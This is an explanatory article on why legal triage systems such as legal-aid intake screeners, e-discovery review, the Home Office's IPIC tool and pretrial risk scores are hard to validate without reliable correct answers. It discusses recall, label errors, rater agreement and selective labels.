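# Validating machine-learning outputs without correct answers: why legal triage systems are hard to test

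## What does a legal triage system decide, and how can it fail unnoticed?

Legal triage means deciding which people, cases or documents get attention from a lawyer, caseworker or court, and how soon. The word comes from medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency when there are too few doctors. Legal aid organisations in the United States received nearly two million requests for help in 2022 and turned away about half of them for lack of resources, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025). Some offices now want software to help them choose. A legal triage system is software that decides or recommends which cases get attention, how urgently, or where they go.

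Validating such a system means finding out how often it is right. Engineers usually do this by comparing a program's output with known correct answers. In legal triage, most of those answers are missing. They are missing most often for people the system turned away, because nobody looked at their cases again.

### Four kinds of system

Legal-aid offices use intake, an interview or online form, to decide whether they can take someone on. Intake collects information such as income, household size, immigration status, address and the applicant's own account of the problem. It ends in an acceptance, a refusal, a referral elsewhere or a flag for human review. Staff at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, apply more than thirty rules, which change when funding changes. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* describes an online tool in Missouri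 that gives applicants only a prediction that the local office will probably accept the case, will probably decline it, or could go either way.

In litigation, each side must hand over the documents that the other side's request covers. Lawyers call these documents responsive. A triage system takes a collection of emails, text messages and scanned files, sometimes millions of them, and either labels each document or ranks them by likely responsiveness. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe the method they favour and have trademarked. Reviewers label a few documents, an algorithm learns from the labels and scores the rest, and the reviewers read some of the highest-scoring documents. The cycle repeats until they find hardly any more responsive documents. Nobody reads the remaining documents, except in a final check.

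The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) for choosing which migrant's case a caseworker should consider next. The *Decision notice* (2024) on a freedom-of-information dispute, issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, includes the department's account of the tool. In that account, business rules include or exclude records according to set conditions, and the tool returns a prioritised list of recommendations, which staff accept or reject. The Home Office says that IPIC is "not trained", so it appears to be a set of written rules and not machine learning, but checking it poses much the same difficulty. Privacy International, the campaign group that made the request, lists the tool's inputs in *Automating the hostile environment*, including detention records, health and vulnerabilities, and data from GPS tags.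 In August 2025 the group complained to the ICO that the tool breaches privacy law, as Computer Weekly reported.

The last kind is used in bail decisions. Some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding the terms of a defendant's release before trial. *How the PSA Works*, from the project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), explains that the tool uses nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current offence and past court appearances. The *PSA Scoring App* turns these into a score from 1 to 6 for the likelihood of missing court, another for the likelihood of a new arrest, and in some cases a flag for violent crime. A locally written grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, then links the scores to conditions of release.

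The Home Office stresses that a person makes the final decision, and the PSA also only informs a person's decision, but recommendations still change what people do. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) cite a randomised trial of Praxis, a grid that converts a risk score and the type of charge into a recommended level of supervision. Pretrial officers with Praxis training were 2.3 times more likely to recommend release than officers without it. Privacy International found that officials using IPIC must give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation. These findings are a good reason to test the recommendations themselves rather than rely on officials to catch the bad ones.

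### Ten thousand applicants

A hypothetical legal-aid service screens 10,000 applicants. It accepts 4,000, and lawyers who open their files find 3,600 of them eligible. It declines the other 6,000, and nobody follows up with them.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Declined | unknown | unknown | 6,000 |

The ground truth is the correct answer for each case, whatever the system or any single reviewer made of it. Evaluators rarely have it. What they have are reference labels, the answers that an evaluation treats as correct, such as the lawyers' verdicts on the 4,000 files. Lawyers make mistakes too, so a reference label can be wrong. (Specialists in document review often write "gold standard" or "ground truth" when they mean a reference label. Grossman and Cormack call its infallibility a "convenient fiction".)

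Precision is the share of selected cases that merited selection. Here it is 3,600 out of 4,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of all deserving cases that the system selected. Write M for the number of eligible people among the 6,000 declined:

recall = 3,600 / (3,600 + M)

Nobody knows M, so nobody knows recall. The elusion rate is the share of declined cases that in fact merited selection, which is M / 6,000. If M is 300, the elusion rate is 5% and recall is 92%. If M is 1,800, the elusion rate is 30% and recall drops to 67%. Precision stays at 90% in both cases, and the service's managers would see exactly the same figures on their screens. (Without any information on the declined group, recall could lie anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.)

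The elusion rate can be misleadingly low when deserving cases are rare. Grossman and Cormack imagine a collection in which 1% of the documents are responsive. A review that discards every document finds none of the responsive ones, yet its elusion rate is only 1%.

People also mistake high precision for high recall. In a 1985 experiment that Grossman and Cormack recount, Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of what they read was relevant, which may explain why they thought the search was going well.

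Measuring M directly requires looking at declined cases, but with random sampling reviewers don't have to look at all of them. In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, so the sample differs from the whole only by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that difference might be. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples one might draw. Grossman and Cormack give the example of 2,400 randomly chosen Canadians, 48 of whom believe that the earth is flat. The estimate is 2%, and the interval runs from 1.48% to 2.65%, which is narrow in percentage terms but represents anywhere from 562,000 to 1,007,000 Canadians. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it would not correct the errors of reviewers who label the sampled cases wrongly.

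### Errors that nobody reports

A silent failure is an error that triggers no alarm, complaint or visible consequence for the operator. Koenecke and colleagues compare it to a logic bug in software, where the program runs, the result looks reasonable and nobody realises that anything went wrong. Of three problems they discuss in legal AI (obtaining data, labelling it and verifying outputs), they judge verification the hardest and most important. They reason that users generally notice when documents are missing and can discount a label they know to be bad, but see no sign of error in a fluent wrong answer.

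Triage makes this worse because one of its two kinds of error is much harder to notice than the other. When the service accepts someone by mistake, a lawyer opens the file, sees that the income is over the limit and closes it. The error takes some time and leaves a record. When the service wrongly declines someone, the record looks like that of any other refusal. The applicant may well believe the refusal is correct, since legal-aid offices rarely publish their screening rules. She may then lose her home, and the office would have no particular reason to hear of it.

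This can make a system worse. Suppose the managers of the invented service see only the 400 wrongly accepted applicants, so they tighten the criteria. The service now accepts 3,000 people, of whom 2,850 are eligible. Precision has risen from 90% to 95%, but 750 eligible people whom the old criteria let in are now declined. None of the figures that the managers routinely see has got worse.

In immigration enforcement, a person has more to fear from being selected than from being overlooked. Someone whom IPIC wrongly recommends for enforcement will feel the consequences, but according to Privacy International the Home Office does not tell migrants about the tool, so the person would not know to blame it. Cases wrongly ranked at the bottom of the list go unnoticed, like those of declined tenants, until somebody reviews the discarded files. Vine (2014), then chief inspector of borders and immigration,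 did this for *An inspection of the Intelligence Management System*. In his sample of files, he found allegations that officials could have investigated but that had been "wrongly categorised as being of no value".

The Home Office says it checks IPIC every year on a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. It did not say in that answer whether the sample includes records that the rules passed over. A check that leaves them out could not detect this kind of error.

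### Why the correct answer is missing

Correct answers may be missing because they are expensive to establish, because nobody ever observes them, or because experts dispute them. A remedy for one of these problems does little for the others, so they need to be considered separately.

The simplest obstacle to checking the system's decisions is the time it takes. An intake worker could check whether a declined applicant's income was under the limit, but an intake interview in San Bernardino takes 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, reviewing all 6,000 declined applicants would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours. The remedy is to check a well-chosen sample of cases.

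When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Pretrial tools predict what people do "while they are on pretrial release", as APPR puts it, so a detained defendant provides no outcome to check the prediction against. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when records hold outcomes only for cases decided one way. Hiring more experts to read the files does not help, because the missing outcomes are not in them. An evaluator has to find defendants who were released and argue that they are comparable to those who were detained. Legal aid has a similar problem, since nobody can observe whether a tenant who never got a lawyer would have kept their home with one.

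Experts sometimes disagree even when they have the whole file. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each team marks as responsive no more than about 70% of what the other marked. They attribute this to the subjective nature of relevance, not to carelessness. Intake workers face a similar problem when they judge whether a case fits the office's priorities. A larger sample would only measure the disagreement more precisely. It might help to have several reviewers for each case and a procedure for reconciling their judgments, or to use a clearer criterion. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that where experts cannot agree on how to apply a label, the concept may need more work.

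A single declined tenant's case can raise all of these difficulties. Her income could be verified with enough resources, but no one can observe how much a lawyer would have helped her, and staff might reasonably dispute whether her case was a priority. An error rate for her group means little until the evaluator specifies whether it measures errors about income, the benefit of a lawyer, or priority.

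### What practitioners want measured

Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* lists screening and triage among the tasks that need explicit quality criteria, but the task it covers in detail is a related one, answering people's legal questions. The lab started with 22 possible criteria, tried them out in interviews and rating sessions with legal experts and members of the public, and arrived at six categories: the types of content in an answer, its accuracy, its presentation, freedom from bias, whether users understand the tool's risks, and the source of the content.

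Much of this applies to triage. An intake system should state eligibility rules correctly, ask for missing facts, refer people to a service that can help, and treat demographic groups alike. A knowledgeable reviewer can judge most of these by reading one answer at a time. Recall, however, has to be measured across all of the system's decisions. A transcript can be polite, clear and legally accurate even if the system turns away a third of the people it should accept.

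The lab's housing-intake project dealt more directly with who gets turned away. In 2024 and 2025, a team of Stanford students worked with the San Bernardino office on a prototype chatbot that interviews tenants, applies the office's criteria and writes a summary for staff. The team set a target of zero critical errors, which meant above all that the chatbot should never reject a client the office should help. The team also wanted the chatbot to agree with human experts on eligibility at least 80% of the time, and to refer clients to a human every time they mentioned something like self-harm.

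To test the prototype, the students wrote 16 scenarios inspired by real cases and had a law student or attorney decide the right outcome for each. The chatbot reached the same outcome about 90% of the time and never turned away an eligible client. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and invented scenarios are tidier than real callers' cases. Even if the test had used 16 eligible clients picked at random from real callers, finding no wrongful rejections would be compatible with a true rate as high as 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

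The design also accounts for part of the success. The team built the chatbot to pass doubtful cases to staff and leave every refusal to a human, in line with the lab's stated preference for false positives over false negatives. The chatbot therefore cannot wrongly refuse anyone itself, but the staff who review its flags still can. The time saved depends on how many cases it flags.

The Stanford Legal Design Lab recommends that, once a system is in use, humans review at least a sample of rejected intakes to find people with good cases. It also asks offices to watch for groups who drop out during the interview, such as people with limited English. Those people would not be counted even among the 6,000 in the example, because they left before the service could decline them.

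## Is there a correct answer to measure against?

An evaluator scores a triage system by comparing its answers with reference labels and counting the mismatches. Some mismatches are the system's mistakes. Others occur because the label is wrong, the rule does not settle the case, or competent lawyers could reasonably disagree. Every mismatch lowers the score by the same amount, but the different causes need different remedies.

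### Mistakes, unclear rules and reasonable disagreement

Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, tested language models on the intake rules of legal-aid programmes in Missouri. In one invented case, a landlord had written an angry letter threatening to evict a tenant with a support animal. The researchers labelled the case a denial, overlooking that the local programme in Kansas City helps tenants at risk of eviction even before the landlord goes to court. Anyone who rereads the rule can see that the label was wrong and correct it.

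In another case, the rule covered people at risk of eviction, but it was unclear whether that included people who had already been evicted. The programme's managers would have to decide what they meant and write it down, because more careful reading couldn't settle the question.

Some of the rules also depend on how severe a tenant's need for repairs is. One attorney might regard a flimsy lock as a danger and another as a nuisance, even though both know the rule and the facts. A manager could replace "severe" with a list of defects, but eventually a tenant would call about one that isn't on it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes a similar distinction between ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to show what its writer meant, and vagueness, where the underlying concept is poorly defined.

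Steenhuis and Westermann call terms like "severity" open-textured, a phrase familiar from legal philosophy. H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where it is unclear whether they apply. A ban on vehicles in a park covers cars, but perhaps not roller skates. In the fringe, Hart thought, existing law gives no answer and the judge has to make a choice. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he argued that even hard cases generally have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole, although lawyers may be unable to prove which answer that is. If Hart is correct, a label on a borderline case records somebody's choice. If Dworkin is correct, the label may be true or false, but a panel of lawyers has no agreed way of showing which. Evaluators are short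 of an answer key either way. (Intake rules are easier than statutes in one respect, because the office that wrote them can rewrite them next week.)

### Checking the labels in Missouri and Oregon

Steenhuis and Westermann built their screening tool with four Missouri programmes. Ordinary code checks the applicant's location and some statutory conditions. A language model checks everything else by reading the programme's written rules and the applicant's account of the problem. It then answers that the applicant qualifies or does not qualify, or it asks a follow-up question.

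To test this step, the researchers had ChatGPT draft tenant scenarios, then reworded them to cover common and borderline situations. For each of the final 16 scenarios, they decided the right first response under the rules of three programmes. The resulting 48 labels were 18 acceptances, 25 denials and 5 follow-up questions. Of the eight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo did best, matching 39 labels (81%), but it had an advantage because the researchers had refined their instructions on it. All eight models are now out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the problems with the labels would affect a test of any model.

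The researchers then reviewed GPT-4-turbo's nine mismatches. They attributed six to the model, two to their own labelling and one to the unclear eviction rule, though elsewhere in the paper they count five model errors. In one of its errors, the model missed that a programme takes disputes over security deposits only when more than $300 is at stake. Counting the two mislabelled cases as correct would raise the model's score from 81% to 85%.

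Both faulty labels were denials of tenants who could have qualified. GPT-4-turbo's published scores imply that it wrongly denied one of the 23 applicants it should have accepted or questioned further. The two researchers therefore wrongly denied more tenants than the program did, at least among the errors anyone noticed.

In a separate check, a managing attorney at one of the programmes read 11 transcripts of conversations with the tool. The attorney judged the outcome correct in 73% of them and thought the tool had missed a useful follow-up question in 63%, yet gave it full marks for overall satisfaction. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to represent the person, whereas they had designed the tool to decide only whether a human should talk to that person. If so, the attorney was judging the tool by a different standard from the one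 it was designed to meet, and more careful labelling would not have resolved the disagreement.

Steenhuis (2025), in *That's So FETCH*, used real queries. The Oregon State Bar, the body to which all the state's lawyers belong, runs a referral service that handles about 100,000 enquiries a year. FETCH is a program that sorts such enquiries into 244 legal topics, so that people reach the right kind of lawyer. It combines the votes of three small language models, a keyword search and an older classifier. The test set held 419 queries that bar staff had labelled in the course of their normal work. FETCH could suggest two topics for each query, and Steenhuis counted it as right if the staff's label was among them. It scored 97.37%, which leaves 11 errors. (About 300 of the labels named only one of 15 broad areas, such as criminal law, which makes a match easier.)

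Two of the 11 errors were duplicates, leaving nine. Steenhuis judged that four of these were probably staff mistakes. For example, staff had filed an enquiry about starting a small-claims case under criminal law, and a driver's appeal over using a mobile device at the wheel under consumer law. Only two were clear errors by FETCH. Another two were ambiguous, including a quarrel with an ex-partner over who owned the dog. In the last case, staff and FETCH had chosen two near-identical categories for a dispute with a neighbour.

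| Cause of the mismatch | Missouri | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 6 | 2 |
| Mistake in the label | 2 | 4 |
| Ambiguous rule or case | 1 | 2 |
| Two names for the same thing | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

So a third of the mismatches in Missouri and seven of the nine in Oregon were not clearly model errors. Steenhuis suggests that staff may be about as accurate as FETCH. They may be, but the nine cases were picked because staff and the program differed, so they are a poor basis for estimating staff accuracy on all 419.

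### Mistakes that the system and the label share

Both checks are biased in the model's favor because the researchers re-examined only the cases in which the model's output differed from the label. This could show that an apparent error was correct, but it could not reveal cases in which the model and the label were both wrong, so the model's score could rise but never fall.

In Missouri, the researchers mislabelled two cases because they had overlooked the same local eviction rule. If GPT-4-turbo had also failed to apply it, its answers would have matched the wrong labels and nobody would have rechecked them. The same could have happened with other rules. In Oregon, 408 matching answers were not rechecked. If the staff and the program made the same mistake in 2% of those, there would be about eight more errors, compared with the two clear ones that Steenhuis found.

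A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Take a question with two possible answers, accept or decline. Let *a* be the share of cases that the system gets right and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to go wrong on a mislabelled case than on any other. System and label are both right in a(1 − e) of cases. They are both wrong in (1 − a)e of cases, and they match there too, because with only two answers two wrong ones must be the same. So:

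observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a system that is 95% accurate and labels that are 10% wrong, this is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The system appears to be 86% accurate. Even a perfect system would appear to be only 90% accurate. (With 244 topics, as in Oregon, two wrong answers need not match, so the second term is smaller.)

An evaluator who knows the label error rate, e, can calculate the program's accuracy as a = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e). Here that is 0.76 / 0.80, or 95% again. But the formula assumes that the program's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, which is often doubtful. A program that learned from an office's past decisions may well overlook the same applicants as the staff who made them. Mistakes that two judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors.

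The next table applies the same two accuracy rates to 1,000 invented cases, first with independent errors and then with strongly correlated ones.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 890 |
| System right, label wrong | 95 | 60 |
| System wrong, label right | 45 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Apparent accuracy | 86% | 93% |
| Apparent accuracy after correcting the mismatches | 95.5% | 99% |
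| True accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Re-examining the mismatches brings the apparent accuracy to within half a point of the truth when errors are independent. With correlated errors it makes the estimate worse, because 40 of the system's 50 mistakes are among the matches, which are not re-examined, and the score rises to 99%. The algebraic correction also fails here. It gives 0.83 / 0.80, or about 104%, which is impossible but at least shows that the errors were not independent.

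The remedy is to re-examine a random sample of the matches along with the mismatches. Neither Missouri nor Oregon did so, and in Missouri it would have meant reading only 39 more cases.

### When high agreement means little

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single labeller can ask several people to label the same cases and report how often they agree. But two reviewers who decline nearly everybody will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two reviewers, corrects for this:

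kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each kept their overall proportions of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 cases. If each says yes to 50 cases, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8, which most people would call good. If each says yes to 95 cases, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and kappa falls just below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, since raw agreement is 90% both times.

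Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) encountered the paradox in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a study of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assessed each case, and three senior law students rated the assessments. The students recorded whether each assessment included four standard steps of analysis, such as addressing the lawfulness of the state's interference. They also scored, from 1 to 5, how comprehensive each step was and how concise the whole assessment was.

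| What the students rated | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step occurs | 97% exact | 0.14 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Comprehensiveness of a step | 87% within one point | 0.09 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Conciseness of the whole | 91% within one point | 0.11 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle graded scales. Raina and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to a known artefact. Nearly every step was present and most scores were near the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.

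They are right about the arithmetic, but the low kappa still carries some information. The students split on 11 of 240 judgments about whether a step occurred. The published averages imply that about 13 of their 720 individual ratings were "absent". Each split includes at least one of those ratings, so at most two are left for the other judgments. Agreeing that a step was missing would have taken three, one from each student, so they never agreed on that. The study is therefore good evidence that the students recognise a step when it is there, but almost no evidence that they can tell when one is missing.

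In triage, the rare answer may be the important one, such as finding a tenant eligible when most are refused. Evaluators should therefore report how often reviewers agree on that answer, alongside overall agreement and kappa, and test enough such cases for the figure to be reliable. Comprehensiveness scores need similar caution, because when most ratings on a five-point scale are 4 or 5, reviewers can easily score within one point of each other.

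### Using official decisions as labels

Evaluators can avoid disputes over labels by using the decisions of people with the authority to decide. A court's ruling is the correct answer in the sense that it binds the parties, but it can still be a bad test of a triage system.

Raina and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's predictions with the court's rulings. The model was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on its instructions. But the court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been right just as often as the model at its worst. The students' scores for the comprehensiveness of the model's reasoning were almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

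The court also has more information than the model. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, the court accepted that the interference had a legal basis, noting that the parties did not dispute this. GPT-5.4 leaned towards finding the interference unlawful. Raina and colleagues point out that the model did not have the parties' submissions, which may explain the difference. A triage system has a similar problem if it works from a short intake form but evaluators score it against a lawyer's decision on the full file. The lawyer's decision may be correct but impossible to reach from the form alone.

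Official decision-makers also disagree with one another, sometimes widely. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed American asylum decisions at four levels, including 133,000 by asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum in none of their Chinese cases, while others granted it in up to 68%.

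A clerk assigns the cases at random, so over many decisions each judge in a court should get a similar mix. The comparison is less direct than giving two judges the same file, and the caseloads may still have differed somewhat. But if those two Miami judges had heard the same applicants, they would have had to disagree on at least 83% of the cases. If an evaluator used their decisions as labels, a program that refused every Colombian applicant would match one judge 95% of the time and the other 12%.

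Grant rates alone cannot show why the judges differ. Some may misapply the law, and others may disagree in good faith about whether to believe an applicant. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that outcomes were also associated with the judge's gender and previous work, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer. They recommended better training and stronger appeals. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration-law scholar, cautioned against drastic responses and argued that people may have to live with some inconsistency.

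Later work suggests that the variation has persisted, though little of it repeats the original comparison exactly. Temple Law's *Ramji-Nogales Publishes Asylum Adjudication Study* describes a later book by the same three scholars, *Lives in the Balance*, which analyses 383,000 asylum-office cases over fourteen years. A press report reposted by Immigration Courtside gives grant rates from 3% to 91% among judges in San Francisco. In it, Schrag says that the level of variation "hasn't changed", while the president of the immigration judges' association discounts the statistics. Human Rights First's *USCIS records reveal systemic disparities in asylum decisions* compares whole offices. In the 2020 fiscal year, the New York office granted asylum to 11% of Venezuelan applicants, against a national average of 30%. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because applicants in New York may differ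 from those elsewhere in ways that applicants before two judges in one court would not. Human Rights First is also a campaign group, and it picked striking examples.

### Having a third person settle the label

The usual response to unreliable labels is adjudication. Two reviewers label each case separately, and a third, often more senior, decides when they disagree. Neither the Missouri nor the Oregon paper describes a procedure like this.

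Adjudication works well against careless mistakes. If two reviewers each independently get 10% of accept-or-decline cases wrong, they will disagree on 18% of cases and make the same mistake on 1%. An adjudicator who resolves every disagreement correctly cuts the label error rate from 10% to 1%. A system that is 95% accurate then appears 94% accurate instead of 86%. This takes slightly more than twice as much reading.

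The calculation again assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Two reviewers who trained in the same office might make the same mistake in 5% of cases, and an adjudicator who sees only disagreements would never see those. Re-examining only the cases where the model's output differs from the reviewers' label also misses any mistakes they share.

An adjudicator can also resolve an unclear rule, as long as she has the authority to say what it means and the office then changes the text. But where lawyers reasonably differ, adjudication replaces two opinions with one. The test set then looks more consistent, but the evaluator can no longer see which cases were contested. If one of the two Miami judges adjudicated the labels for an asylum tool, the tool's score would depend heavily on which judge it was.

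### Keeping the spread of expert answers

Evaluators could instead record the disagreement and use it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting each reviewer mark every answer they consider reasonable (a "response set") rather than making them pick one (a "forced choice").

Suppose ten lawyers consider the tenant with the flimsy lock. Two think the office must accept her, two think it must decline, and six think either decision would be reasonable. Each lawyer must pick one answer. If the six lean towards helping, the vote is eight to two for acceptance. If they are worried about the workload, it is eight to two against. The lawyers' views about the case are the same in both votes, but the majority label flips. A system that declines her is marked wrong in one test and right in the other, though eight of the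 ten lawyers would consider its answer reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues model reviewers' recorded answers as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the distribution of response sets that reviewers would give if they were careful and consistent, E represents lapses of attention, and F represents how people choose when they think more than one answer is reasonable. Evaluators normally see only O, the forced choices. To recover θ, they need to know something about both E and F, but asking reviewers for response sets directly removes the need to guess F. Guerdan and colleagues assume that all reviewers have the same error rate on a given item, which is unlikely if some are experienced attorneys and others are students.

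The evidence that this matters in practice comes from outside law. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, with the aim of choosing the best AI grader, a language model that judges another system's outputs. Validating with forced choices sometimes led to choosing a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The gap in a legal-aid office could be smaller or larger.

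A drawback of response sets in triage is that the system can't be marked wrong when lawyers consider both answers reasonable. A system that declined every borderline applicant and one that accepted them all would both get perfect scores on those cases, despite treating people very differently. Evaluators should therefore report settled and contested cases separately, and give the share of contested cases that the system declined. The office must also decide what the system should do when lawyers disagree, such as sending a case to a human whenever at least three in ten would accept it. Guerdan and colleagues treat such a cut-off as a policy decision, and the office cannot derive it from the lawyers' ratings.

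### Comparing with the current process

The last response is to stop measuring correctness and instead assess whether the new system is riskier than what it would replace. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sets out a framework for this comparison. It defines marginal risk as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the existing one.

They give two more reasons for avoiding ground truth, besides cost, unobserved outcomes and expert disagreement. The truth may emerge late, as when a supplier's fraud comes to light years after a government approved the supplier. Organisations may also withhold it because they would rather not track how accurate their human reviewers are, even though they could.

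MARIA replaces correctness with things an evaluator can observe in both systems. These include whether a system gives the same answer to a repeated or reworded input, how often it agrees with human reviewers, how fast it works, and how it performs against the other system in structured games, such as trying to persuade it. One system beats another only if it is no worse on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither beats the other, the evaluator calls them incomparable.

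Chen and colleagues tried part of the framework on a proposal to replace a human reviewer with a language model. In the organisation they studied, two people score each application and a third steps in if their scores are far apart. The researchers had the model score every application ten times and found it stable, though slightly more sensitive than the humans to changes in wording. It agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other. It also saved time, introduced new security risks and may have favoured large vendors. Chen and colleagues give no figures for these findings. Such mixed results would make the processes with and without the model incomparable under the framework's rule.

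Unreliable labels can still show whether the staff or the new system is more accurate. Suppose an evaluator scores both against the same accept-or-decline labels, and the label errors are independent of both. By the earlier formula, the measured gap in accuracy is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, so it shrinks but never reverses as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 95% and 85% appear as 86% and 78%. The comparison breaks down if the staff wrote the labels, because they would then be scored against their own decisions.

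MARIA's observable measures need no labels, but they are less direct evidence of correctness. Consistency is useful to measure, but the imaginary program that refuses every Colombian applicant is perfectly consistent. Low agreement with humans is also hard to interpret, because the model may be making mistakes or avoiding ones that the humans share.

Chen and colleagues also explicitly assume that the existing process has tolerable risks, which is often in doubt in legal triage. A comparison with that process can show that a new system is no worse, but it cannot show that either is good enough. Suppose a legal-aid office's staff overlook 1,800 of 5,400 eligible applicants and a new program would overlook 1,700. The program would do better than the staff but still miss nearly a third of the people it should help.

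Even that comparison requires measuring how well the staff perform. Steenhuis and Westermann wrote that their model's errors were similar to those a human intake worker might make, but they had not tested any intake workers and left that for later research. A year later, in the Oregon paper, Steenhuis was still looking for a way to measure how well humans do the job.

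## What do later outcomes reveal, and what do they hide?

An office that runs a triage system usually knows how many applicants appealed or complained, how often staff overrode a recommendation and how much time they saved. Evaluators often use these figures as proxy metrics, which are measurable substitutes for correctness. They are easy to collect, but each reflects only some errors.

### Figures the office already has

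| Proxy metric | An error that would move it | An error that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals and reversals | A wrong refusal that the applicant recognises and has time to contest | A wrong refusal that the applicant believes, or any wrong acceptance |
| Complaints | A rude, slow or plainly absurd answer | A polite and plausible wrong refusal |
| Repeat applications | A wrong refusal of someone who still needs help and tries again | A wrong refusal of someone who has given up or already lost her home |
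| Staff overrides | A recommendation that looks wrong to the person reading it | A mistake that staff would also make |
| Time saved | A wrong acceptance, which costs a lawyer time | A wrong refusal, which makes the figure look better |
| User confidence | A mistake that users can see | A fluent mistake |

Suppose 120 of the 6,000 declined applicants in the running example appeal, and 60 win. Neither the 50% success rate among appeals nor the 1% of refusals overturned estimates the elusion rate, because the people who appealed are not a random sample of the people declined. If the reversals were correct, the system wrongly declined at least 60 people. A fall in appeals is harder to interpret, since either better decisions or a more confusing refusal letter could cause it.

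Errors can increase the time a triage system saves. The hypothetical service's tighter criteria saved its lawyers 500 hours, at half an hour per file, mostly by turning away eligible people. Users can also be confident in a tool that is inaccurate, as with the attorney who gave the Missouri screening tool the highest satisfaction score.

An override shows that a staff member disagreed with the system, but the staff member may have been wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations performed worse than the algorithm when they did so. Acceptance does not show that a recommendation was right either. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail decisions made with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient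 decisions by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge could point to the recommendation if a released defendant later committed a violent crime. A low override rate could therefore mean that the system is usually right or that staff tend to follow it.

These figures are still useful as warning signs. If appeals double after a software update, and neither the refusal letters nor the mix of applicants has changed, the office should investigate. Each successful appeal also gives it a specific error to trace. Low figures are much weaker evidence that the system is working, because many people may be wrongly declined and never challenge the decision.

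### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Bail is the standard example of selective labels, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) formalised this difficulty for machine learning, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) examined it at length. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, often those who already look ill, so a study of those patients can give a wrong estimate of how accurate a cheaper test would be for everybody.

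The defendants whom judges release can differ from those they jail in ways that no record shows. Suppose a judge releases young defendants if their relatives come to the hearing and jails them otherwise. The court's database records age but not whether relatives came. Nearly all of the released young defendants return to court, so a program trained on those records predicts that young defendants will return. A test on other released defendants would confirm that prediction. The program might then recommend release for the young people whom the judge had good reason to jail.

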